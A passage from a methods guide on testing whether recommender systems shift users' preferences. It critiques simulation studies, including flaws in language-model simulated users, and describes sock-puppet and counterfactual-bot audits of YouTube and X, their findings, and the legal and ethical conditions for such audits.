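If the assumed choice model is wrong, the tester may see a preference shift that never happened or miss a real one. Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving the learner incorrect values of β, which sets how consistent users' choices are. The learner's preference estimates stayed close to those from an exact calculation that used the true dynamics, but they got worse as the error in β grew, and so did the predictions of users' choices. A platform can observe choices but not preferences, so a tester can try several choice models and prefer the one that best predicts choices held back from training.

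The test was fairly mild because the incorrect model had the right formula and only the wrong β. It did not include users who, for example, ignore the whole slate or click the top item out of habit.

Even a model that predicts every choice correctly can't fully separate preferences from noise, because choices in the logit formula depend only on β multiplied by value. A user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) and a β of 4 behaves exactly like a user with preferences (3.2, 2.4) and a β of 1, whatever the slate. It's impossible to tell from clicks whether someone has come to want things four times as much or has become four times as consistent. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length of every preference vector at 1, but this is only a convention. If the vectors were four times as long and β a quarter as large, users would make the same choices, but every distance between preferences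 would be four times as large. This is another reason not to read much into the size of a distance.

More varied slates can resolve some other ambiguities. The user who now picks football over cookery 69% of the time could be doing so because β has risen to 4 or because the preferences have moved to (0.98, 0.18). If this user is offered a football video and a video about neither topic, worth 0, they will pick football 96% of the time under the first explanation and 73% under the second. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can produce the same choices. This wasn't a problem in their experiment, where they described each belief as a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves around the circle, but real preferences may not fit such a simple shape.

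### One choice rule for everyone

Most simulators give all users the same choice rule. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 such rules against the behaviour of 2,461 real users of the film site MovieLens. The rules included taking the top two recommendations, picking two at random and favouring higher-ranked films to various degrees. After 24 simulated steps of 30 days each, Ungruh and colleagues compared the mix of genres in each simulated profile with that in the same person's real profile. With one standard recommender, no rule was the closest match for more than 25.8% of users.

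That figure may overstate how much users vary, because several of the rules are nearly identical. Five of the 14 are versions of the winning rule with different settings, and together they fit best for 54% of users. Another kind of rule still fits the other 46% better.

Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the rule that had suited that person best. This "mosaic" matched real profiles more closely with three of the four other recommenders, but the largest gain was from 0.873 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Picking at random from random recommendations already scored 0.840, presumably because every simulated profile starts with a year of the person's real ratings. The researchers also chose each person's rule using the same two years of data they tested it on. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people differ than that the mosaic can predict their behavior.

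If all simulated users follow the same choice rule, a manipulation test can miss the people who are most affected. If 5% of users shift by 60 degrees and nobody else shifts, the average shift is 3 degrees, which looks harmless. A tester should simulate groups with different choice rules and different susceptibility, and report the shift among the most affected users as well as the average. This is still necessary when language models simulate the users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites work in which evaluations with language-model users obscured differences between demographic groups.

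### Language models that play the user badly

Designers of language-model users often specify what the user likes separately from how long the user keeps browsing. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that how active a simulated user is also affects the preferences it expresses. When they changed users' activity trait from low to high, leaving their tastes and the recommended films the same, the average satisfaction score rose from 4.85 to 7.12 in SimUSER and from 3.18 to 7.44 in Agent4Rec, another simulator.

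Even with nine bad films for every good one, Agent4Rec's satisfaction score still rose with user activity, from 3.06 to 6.51. A very active simulated user with a bad list was about twice as satisfied as an inactive one with a much better list. Real people don't seem to behave like this. On MovieLens, more active users tend to give lower ratings (a rank correlation of −0.366), though the same pattern is very weak for CDs on Amazon (−0.069).

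This fault could easily produce a false finding of preference change. When shown the same pages, the highly active simulated users chose films further from the tastes in their own descriptions. A tester who offered them the same choice before and after would record a preference shift, even though only the browsing trait had changed. Kim and colleagues propose telling the language model whether each page meets the user's usual standard, and making the user leave after two poor pages in a row. They report that this reduces the interference. But the simulated users then leave partly because of the researchers' rule, so the simulation can't be evidence about when real people would leave.

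Language-model users also tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks that involved working with an AI agent. The simulated users were excessively cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that a simulated customer who can't decline the goal has a fixed willingness to buy, so the simulation can't predict that willingness. Both studies concern conversations rather than feeds, but a simulated user who rarely ignores a feed's recommendations or leaves will also make the recommender look more powerful than it is.

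A few small test runs can expose these faults. The tester can change one trait at a time and check whether any results change that shouldn't, include a deliberately bad recommender, and repeat the test with a different language model. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend recording every input, action, stated reason and model version so that others can trace a strange choice to its source. They also suggest giving a person and a simulated user the same task, but warn that one such comparison can help diagnose faults without statistically validating the simulator.

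### Matching clicks and matching preference change

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems built on AI agents, asks whether a simulator matches both the distribution of real behaviour and people's causal responses. A simulator can match the distribution but get the causal responses wrong. Suppose a log shows a group of users clicking on more and more football. One simulator can reproduce the log perfectly by giving the users a fixed taste for football, which the recommender gradually discovers. Another can do so by making them grow fonder of football as they watch it. But the two simulators predict different things about what these users would want today if they had seen a random feed all along.

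As of late 2026, nobody seems to have shown that a simulator accurately reproduces how real people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues checked preferences against simulated users, and Bougie and Watanabe's live data covered page visits. Ungruh and colleagues come closest because they followed real people for two years. However, they compared the genres people consumed rather than what people would choose from the same set of films. The real people also used MovieLens, which makes its own recommendations, while the simulated users received theirs from other algorithms, so a mismatch could come from the choice rule or from the recommender.

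To check simulated users properly, a tester would randomly assign real people to different feeds and offer everyone the same items to choose from before and after. The tester would also put simulated counterparts through the same feeds and see whether their choices changed as much as people's did.

### A checklist for judging a simulation study

Readers can usually answer the early questions in this list from the paper alone, but some of the later ones require code, data or new runs.

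1. **What does the study claim?** To show that a training method could exploit a weakness, the weakness only has to be plausible. To rank policies, the simulator's errors must be smaller than the gaps between them. A forecast needs evidence from real people.
2. **Can the users' preferences change?** If they can't, the study measures exposure or consumption, even if its title refers to preferences.
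3. **What is the comparison?** Look for the same users over the same period under a baseline such as a random feed. For a claim of user tampering, look for a policy retrained with the link from recommendations to preferences cut.
4. **Where does the effect vanish?** The study should vary the speed of preference change, the length of the episode and the starting mix of users. A result from a single setting is only an example.
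5. **Does the result survive another reasonable measure?** If it doesn't, the conclusion applies only to the measure that the researchers chose.
6. **How large are the simulator's errors?** Ignore differences between policies that are smaller than the errors.
7. **Do other choice models give the same answer?** At least one of them should let users reject everything on the slate.
8. **Who shifts the most?** An average isn't enough. Ask for the whole distribution, or at least the most affected users.
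9. **If a language model plays the users, what happens when only their activity changes, or only the language model?** Their tastes should stay the same, and they should be less satisfied with a bad recommender than with a good one.
10. **Is the code public?** Without it, replicating even a well-described simulation can take months, as Winecoff and colleagues found.
11. **Has anyone compared the simulated preference change with a change in real people?** If not, disregard the size of the shift.

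## Running a sock-puppet audit of a live platform

Outsiders can test YouTube's live recommender with sock puppets, even though they can't retrain it. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets to test whether YouTube leads viewers to more partisan and more extreme political videos. The audit shows what each step involves and how much the answer depends on seemingly minor choices.

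### The hypothesis and the accounts

An audit starts with a falsifiable claim about what the platform recommends. It can't test whether YouTube radicalises people, because sock puppets have no beliefs to change. Haroon and colleagues instead asked whether recommendations match the politics of what a puppet has watched, whether they become more extreme as the puppet follows them, and whether they lead to conspiratorial or extremist channels.

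It also helps to write down anything that must be true for the audit's question to make sense. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a viewer surrounded by conspiracy videos can get away from them. That question assumes that watching such videos leads YouTube to show more of them, so they had to test this first.

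The auditor then decides whether the puppets will sign in. Haroon and colleagues' puppets did not, because Google asks for phone verification and 100,000 phone numbers are hard to obtain. YouTube can still personalise recommendations for signed-out puppets through cookies. Signing in is closer to how many people use the site and is the only way to test features such as deleting videos from the watch history. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) needed those features for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, so they gave each puppet its own Google account.

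It is safest to use a fresh account for every run. Srba and colleagues reused accounts after clearing the history, but first checked by hand that the cleared history no longer affected the recommendations. Everything that isn't under test should be the same for all puppets, including age, gender, browser and location. Liu and colleagues ran their puppets from a single data-centre region but gave each a separate IP address, in case YouTube treated puppets with a shared address as one household.

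### Training and behaviour afterwards

Training gives the puppet a viewing history. Haroon and colleagues had each puppet watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. Srba and colleagues' puppets watched 40 conspiracy videos for up to 30 minutes each, which could take 20 hours. Short training makes it practical to run many puppets, while long training gives the platform more data about each one. Researchers can run a pilot to find out how much training a particular topic needs. In Srba and colleagues' pilot, the recommendations sometimes changed after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more, so they chose 40.

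Training a puppet on videos from one category gives a clean contrast, but few people watch like that. Haroon and colleagues also trained about thirty puppets on a mixture of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos. Auditors can get closer to real viewing by copying real users' watch histories, as Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024).

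After training, the puppet needs a fixed rule for what to do next. Haroon and colleagues' puppets opened a seed video, picked at random from all the training videos, and then watched whatever YouTube queued next, for 20 steps. Because the puppets never choose, any difference between the videos two groups see comes from the platform. But real people turn down most of what a platform offers, so the results show what would happen to someone who accepted everything, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge. A more lifelike rule, such as letting a language model pick the videos, makes it harder to tell whether the platform or the rule caused a change.

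### What to record

YouTube recommends videos in several places, and an auditor should treat them separately. The homepage shows a grid of suggestions before the user has picked a video. The sidebar lists suggestions next to the video that is playing, and autoplay starts one of them when that video ends. Search results are a fourth source.

The homepage reflects the viewer's history most directly. Recommendations beside a video also depend on that video, which can have more influence than the history. In the preprint *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) compared the trails of their most right-leaning puppets with those of centre puppets. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of political slant. It was 0.228 when each group started from a video matching its own slant, and 0.060 when both started from a centre video. To measure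 the effect of history, an auditor should therefore collect sidebar recommendations from the same video every time.

The auditor also has to decide how far down the list of recommendations to read. Haroon and colleagues analysed both the first homepage recommendation and the first eight, about as many as a visitor sees without scrolling.

### Labelling the videos

Haroon and colleagues' puppets came across almost 400,000 different videos, far too many to watch. They scored each video by who shared it on Twitter. For everyone who had tweeted a link to the video, they counted the well-known left-wing and right-wing figures whom that person followed:

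slant = (right-wing figures − left-wing figures) ÷ (right-wing figures + left-wing figures)

If the people who shared a video follow 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones between them, its slant is (30 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.5. Scores from 0.2 to 0.6 count as right and scores of 0.6 or more as very right, with the same cut-offs on the left. Scoring each video separately avoids assuming that everything on a channel has the same politics. But the score measures a video's audience, not its content, so an ordinary speech on tax that only conservatives share would score close to 1. Haroon and colleagues therefore also used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as "Conspiracy", "QAnon" and "Alt-right". Such lists are closer to what people mean by extreme, but they go out of date and miss new channels.

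Human labels are more accurate than a classifier's but much slower to produce. Srba and colleagues labelled 2,914 videos by hand as promoting a conspiracy theory, debunking it or neutral, then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label 13,801 more. The classifier was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 65% of the promoting videos and mistook 4% of the neutral ones for promoting. If 40 out of 1,000 videos promoted a conspiracy theory and the rest were neutral, it would find 26 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 38 others, so most of the videos it flagged would be neutral. When auditors are looking for something rare, people should check everything the classifier flags.

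### Control accounts

Identical puppets get different recommendations. In Srba and colleagues' pilot, repeated runs of one set-up shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. A difference of about 30% between a left-wing and a right-wing puppet could therefore be due to chance, so an auditor needs several identical puppets in every group. Srba and colleagues ran ten for each topic.

A control puppet with no history shows what the platform recommends to new users. A control puppet that goes through the training and then does nothing shows whether the effect fades by itself. All the puppets should run at the same time, because a big news story can change everyone's feed overnight.

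Haroon and colleagues compared their partisan puppets with puppets trained on centre videos. This comparison shows the effect of a partisan history relative to a moderate one, but not what YouTube would show a new user. With 100,000 puppets, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters much more than its significance.

### What Haroon and colleagues found

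Training had a clear effect on the homepage:

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First video is from the puppet's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First video is from the puppet's own side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First eight videos: own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight videos: own side | 57.2% | 68.7% |

The homepage was still more varied than the training videos, which all came from one category. The first recommendation came from the opposite side 16% of the time for very-left puppets and 8% of the time for very-right ones.

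The trails are harder to interpret. Haroon and colleagues divided the share of very-right videos at each step by the share among the seed videos. For very-right puppets, this ratio was 1.7 after one step and 1.37 after 20. They describe the second figure as a 37% increase as these users continue to watch. But the seeds were chosen at random, so YouTube's personalisation begins at the first step, and very-right videos were less common at the end of the trail than after that step. The figures support the claim that YouTube gives right-wing viewers a larger share of right-wing videos, but they are weak evidence that this share keeps rising as they watch. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly level.

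The videos also did not become much more extreme. Between the start and the end of the trail, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. Haroon and colleagues call these shifts too small to matter much for democracy, and found no such shift for the three more moderate groups. However, they averaged only the videos in each puppet's own category. A centre puppet's average therefore had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so this measure could not have detected YouTube leading it to the far right.

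The channel lists don't have this problem. Videos from the listed channels rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets came across at least one. The share was 40% for very-right puppets and 32% for centre ones. These shares are consistent with the low percentages per step, because if each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of all trails will include one.

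Haroon and colleagues also suggest that the algorithm has a right-wing bias. The puppets with the mixed diet got recommendations that leaned heavily right, and 44% of first recommendations for centre puppets were right or very right. This evidence is weaker than the rest. In the preprint, which reports the same totals of videos watched, the median homepage recommendation for centre puppets was very slightly left, at −0.04. The lean seems to depend on which recommendations one counts and how one scores them. It could also reflect what is available on YouTube, and puppets with no history would have helped to test this.

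### Pushing the recommendations back

The preprint also tests a remedy that doesn't need YouTube's cooperation. Haroon and colleagues built a tool called CenterTube, which plays extra videos in the background while the user is away, in order to balance the homepage. A reinforcement-learning program looks at the slant of the homepage videos and chooses to play a left-wing, centre or right-wing one. Its reward is highest, at 0, when the average slant of the homepage is 0. (A homepage split evenly between the far left and the far right would also earn the top reward.)

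For left-wing puppets, 100 extra videos reduced the left-wing share of the homepage from 51% to 37% and raised the right-wing share from 17% to 27%. The first 25 extra videos produced more than half of the change. For right-wing puppets, the right-wing share fell only from 45% to 42%, although the left-wing share rose from 24% to 29%. By then each puppet had watched as many extra videos as original ones, so the original 100 still strongly influenced its homepage.

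The program mostly learned to play videos from the other side. Haroon and colleagues compared homepages before and after the program ran, but they didn't compare the program with a simple rule of always playing videos from the other side, so the reinforcement learning may add little.

### Leaving a misinformation bubble

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested whether a viewer can undo the effect of a history of conspiracy videos by watching videos that debunk them. Srba and colleagues' paper extends the same study with homepage results, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

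In March 2021, puppets watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. The researchers scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted a conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked one and 0 otherwise. These are the averages for the top ten recommendations beside the videos:

| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
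| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

In the first phase, recommendations became significantly worse only for the 9/11 and vaccine topics. In the second phase, they improved significantly for every topic except the moon landing, and most of the improvement came suddenly, after the first debunking video. Search results did not develop a bubble in either phase.

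The sudden improvement may be partly an effect of where the puppets collected recommendations. They collected them beside promoting videos at the end of the first phase and beside debunking videos at the end of the second, and a debunking video probably has other debunking videos next to it whoever is watching. For the 9/11 topic, the share of promoting videos in the sidebar rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. On the homepage, it rose from 3% to 19% but fell only to 15%, so YouTube was apparently still using the puppet's earlier viewing to choose recommendations. The homepage percentages are rough because the labels came largely from the classifier. In the other four topics, the homepage did improve after the debunking videos.

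The study also had no puppets that stayed idle after the first phase, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### Which user controls work

Liu and colleagues' experiment fixes both problems. In August 2022, their puppets watched 40 videos on either the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each puppet then repeated one method of getting rid of the topic 40 times, except the control puppets, which only refreshed the homepage. All puppets collected sidebar recommendations from the same video before and after.

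| What the puppet did 40 times | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleted a watched video from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliked a watched video | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watched a neutral news video | −38% | 2 of 4 |
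| Disliked a recommended video | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshed the homepage | +32% | 0 of 4 |

The last row shows that the topics did not fade by themselves. Without the do-nothing group, a sceptic could say that they would have.

Each result for a single topic comes from only five puppets and 50 recommendations. With five puppets, an exact version of the test that Liu and colleagues used can reach significance only if all five change in the same direction, so the test will miss many real effects. Liu and colleagues found that no control had a significant effect on the sidebar. The shares stayed about level for most controls, but among puppets that watched neutral news, the share of antitheist videos fell from 28% to 6%, and even that drop wasn't significant. It is safer to say that the controls have much less effect on the sidebar than on the homepage.

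Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube. About 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. People who had used "Don't recommend channel" to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness at 4.10 out of 5 on average, while people who had used "Not interested" for this rated it 3.42. Users of "Don't recommend channel" may have been judging by whether the channel went away. In the audit, the button nearly always removed the channel, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage.

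### The system's picture of a user

In these experiments, YouTube's profile of a user changed within hours, and some signals affected it much more than others. Puppets that deleted videos from their history 40 times, enough to remove everything they had watched, still had 24% antitheist videos on their homepage, compared with 11% across all the antitheism puppets at the start. With so few puppets, that could be chance, or YouTube could be keeping what it learned somewhere other than the visible history.

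These results aren't evidence of what anyone wants, because a sock puppet, unlike a simulated user in T-RECS, has no list of actual preferences. The auditor sees only the recommender's estimate of preferences, as reflected in the recommendations. The puppet that clicked "Not interested" 40 times never had any interest in the alt-right, so its clicks don't show that it lost interest.

With a real person, the platform's estimate of their preferences can differ from what they actually prefer. Someone who clears an embarrassing watch history may still want the same videos and search for them the next day, and someone who lost interest in conspiracy theories months ago may still find them on the homepage. So when Srba and colleagues report that watching debunking videos can burst a filter bubble, they mean that it changes the recommendations. A person who believes that the US government planned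 9/11 would be unlikely to watch 40 videos arguing the opposite, and might not change their mind if they did.

### YouTube and TikTok in 2026

An audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan shows that recommendations can be far from what a viewer has signalled. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) was prompted by Kyrgyz parents' fears that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian. The researchers ran puppets from machines inside the country, used each puppet only once, and had research assistants label the language of 10,741 videos. Puppets that watched a series of Kyrgyz-language cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than new users did. One possible reason is that the recommendations depended more on the videos being cartoons than on their language, and most of what YouTube offers children there is in Russian. The results were similar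 in the capital, where many people speak Russian, and in a village where hardly anyone does.

The parents fear that their children's preferences will change, but the audit confirms only the part of that fear that concerns exposure. For evidence of preference change, Escher and colleagues rely on months of observing families, during which children repeated Russian phrases from their favourite videos. They also found that the Russian share falls when parents and children use the same device, presumably because the parents' viewing also influences the recommendations.

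In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired each TikTok puppet posing as a minor with one posing as an adult with the same interests. Over ten days, three such pairs collected 7,095 videos, of which a vision-language model classed 1,346 as some kind of advertising. EU law forbids matching official ads to minors' interests, and TikTok did not appear to do so. But videos in which influencers or brands promote products matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than official ads matched the adults' interests. The paired design is a good way to isolate the effect of age, but three pairs are very few, even with thousands of videos, because videos shown to the same account aren't independent of one another.

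### Permission

YouTube's terms of service forbid automated access without its permission, except where the law allows it. Haroon and colleagues had lawyers for the University of California review their plans. The lawyers cited legal precedent for the view that the audit would not violate YouTube's terms or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly because of the constitutional protection of free speech. The law differs between countries, so an auditor elsewhere should get their own legal advice. A platform can also close the accounts it detects, even if the audit is legal.

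Ethics boards usually have little to object to, because sock puppets aren't people. Haroon and colleagues' board exempted their study for this reason. But puppets can affect people. Haroon and colleagues' puppets played 23,735 training videos nearly 10 million times, an average of about 420 times each, which could noticeably raise the view count of a small extremist channel. Srba and colleagues used only videos that already had at least 1,000 views. Liu and colleagues withdrew their puppets' dislikes and other negative feedback after each run to avoid harming the videos' creators. People who label the videos also need protection. Srba and colleagues' labellers took regular breaks and filled in a questionnaire at the end to check whether they had begun to believe in conspiracy theories.

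The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their systems create and, under Article 37, pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Act at least once a year. A sock-puppet study by outsiders is separate from this audit.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests can ask for access to data that the platform already makes public. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study risks to the EU as a whole. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Internal data could show what real users watched and what the platform had offered them, which sock puppets can't show. But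 Article 40 doesn't mention fake accounts, so it doesn't expressly permit auditors to run them.

Article 38 may be more useful to someone planning an audit. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor in the EU can run half of the puppets on that version as a control group and the other half on the usual one.

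## Isolating the algorithm's effect with matched accounts

If an account's feed is full of right-wing videos, the recommender may be promoting them, or the account's owner may have been choosing them for years. The recommender could also be showing fewer of them than the owner would pick. To find out what the algorithm contributes, an auditor needs two accounts that differ in only one respect.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that neither browsing records nor ordinary sock puppets provide such a pair. Browsing records show what people clicked on, but not what the platform offered them or what they would have watched without it. A sock puppet shows what the platform offers to an account that follows a rule, but not what a person with the same history would have watched. Suppose a puppet accepts every recommendation, and 30% of the videos it watches are far-right. The recommendations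 are more moderate than a matching person's own choices if that person would have chosen 40%, and more extreme if the person would have chosen 10%, but the puppet's result can't show which is true.

Auditors have built matched accounts either by giving them the same history and varying who chooses the next video, or by giving them the same behaviour and varying what the platform knows about their owners.

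### Replaying a real person's viewing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 people in a representative US panel, from October 2021 to December 2022. They took 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive videos from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They scored each video's political leaning by its channel, on a scale where positive numbers are right-wing, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They counted videos above 0.16 as far-right.

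Only 1.12% of the histories fell into the far-right group, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two. The researchers instead chose 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They call these 125 "focal users", although the 93 far-right histories came from at most 90 people. They sorted the histories using only the first 60 videos, so what people watched later didn't affect the selection.

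For each history, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos at the same time. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot did something different:

- The control bot went on watching what the real person had watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
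- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The last three are the counterfactual bots. All four watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, so months of viewing took two or three days. To allow for chance, the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most histories, making 1,304 runs in total.

The result is a subtraction:

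gap = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

A positive gap means that the person's own path was further to the right than the recommendations.

| Counterfactual bot | Estimated gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

(Strictly, these are the intercepts of regressions that also include the numbers of centre, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. They are average gaps only if the regressions measure those numbers from their means.)

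The gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report in their preprint that it was small for centrists, with an effect size below 0.2. They found similar results in an extra experiment with far-left histories and in another where the bots also subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect, and that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. They limit this conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content. This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' finding that partisan puppets get partisan homepages, because a right-wing user's homepage can be well to the right of a centrist's and still be less right-wing than what that user chooses to watch.

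They also found no sign that the gap grew or shrank over the 60 steps. However, a slow drift is still possible, because they give the change per step as 0.000, and a change of 0.0004 would round to that figure. Over 60 steps it would add up to 0.024, nearly as much as the whole gap for the up-next bot. The table in the preprint marks this coefficient as statistically significant for that bot, although the text describes it as zero.

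### How long a far-right history lasts

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage's average score had also settled in the moderate range by then, but a few far-right videos were still appearing on the homepage after 90 videos. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but did not affect the sidebar.

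Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this "forgetting", but the term fits the homepage better than the sidebar. The bots recorded the sidebar beside the video they were watching, so part of the fall in the sidebar may come from the new videos themselves, as in Srba and colleagues' audit.

### What the gap measures

Hosseinmardi and colleagues label the gap "preference", and in the Annenberg School for Communication's announcement of the study, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi says it corresponds to an "intrinsic preference" of users. That claim is too strong, because the control bot replays what a person watched while YouTube was recommending videos to them, and some of those videos presumably came from the sidebar or the homepage. The gap therefore measures what a person's choices add when they choose with a recommender's help, compared with following the recommender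 alone.

To find out what the recommender adds, an auditor would need to know what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that earlier studies lacked this comparison. Their bots can't provide it either, because there is no record of the users they are based on using YouTube without its recommendations.

This matters most for slow changes in preference. Two people, Anna and Ben, might both have viewing that now averages 0.15. Anna has always had these tastes, while Ben's viewing averaged 0.05 until two years of recommendations changed what he wanted. If their last 120 videos are the same, the experiment will give the same gap for both and count it as preference. The study's introduction describes a feedback loop between users' preferences and the platform, but its results treat preferences as "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the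 system. The design can't test that assumption, since every bot starts from a history that the loop has already shaped.

The same problem affects an analysis of people who had watched two to four far-right videos in quick succession just before the bots' paths split. The gap was generally wider after such bursts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that a burst signals a change in the person's preferences, and that the recommender does not respond by suddenly showing more far-right videos. But the gap could widen even if the recommender did respond this way. If the person's average rose from 0.10 to 0.20 after a burst and the recommendations' average rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the gap would double even though the recommendations had become twice as partisan.

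"Moderating" may also be the wrong word for some of the effect. The average falls whether the bot gets videos with milder politics or videos with no politics. Suppose the person watches ten political videos that average 0.15, while the bot gets five like those and five cookery videos that score 0. The bot's average is 0.075, but its political videos are no more moderate than the person's. Given the same recommendations, the person could skip the cookery videos and watch the other five.

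The study does support the narrower claim that someone who let YouTube choose every video in early 2023 would, over the next 60 videos, have watched less partisan content than real people with the same history did. This is good evidence against the popular view that the recommender pushes passive viewers towards the extremes. It doesn't show whether recommendations changed what anyone wanted, which takes experiments on people, such as those in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

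Repeating the experiment would be difficult now because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube has stopped offering the data-access functions that made such studies practical. A new version would ideally include mobile viewing, which the panel did not cover, and run at normal speed, since YouTube may respond differently to months of viewing packed into a weekend.

### Same behaviour, different profile

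Suppose a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds. The platform may be responding to their ages, or they may simply behave differently. Scripted sock puppets often have the same flaw, because an auditor who wants a "young" puppet usually makes it click on different things. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two by giving accounts identical rules of behaviour and different profiles. They define the quantity they want as the policy-conditional signal response:

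Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is the rule by which the account reacts to posts. Morosini and colleagues call it the user's policy, which is separate from the recommender's policy. The signals s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the information available to the platform, such as a declared age of 25 or 55. Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over all possible runs. An audit that compares a young puppet with an old one usually changes both π and s, so it can't show which of them caused a difference in Y.

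The rule in this study is a prompt for the language model GPT-4o. Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race and education level drawn from US population data, and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. The model received the persona with each post and selected whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They planned to use 1,120 accounts on X, 80 per persona. A quarter had profiles that matched the persona. The others differed in one signal: the location of the internet address, the birth date, or the gender suggested by the display name. The prompt stayed the same, so an account with a 30-year-old persona kept behaving like a 30-year-old's even when X had a birth date for someone of 70.

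The accounts ran from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election. X's verification checks blocked many accounts at sign-up, and only 826 ran. They recorded more than 200,000 exposures. Half of their sessions were on the algorithmic For You feed and half were on the chronological Following feed.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | Implied share of For You |
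|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | 6.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |

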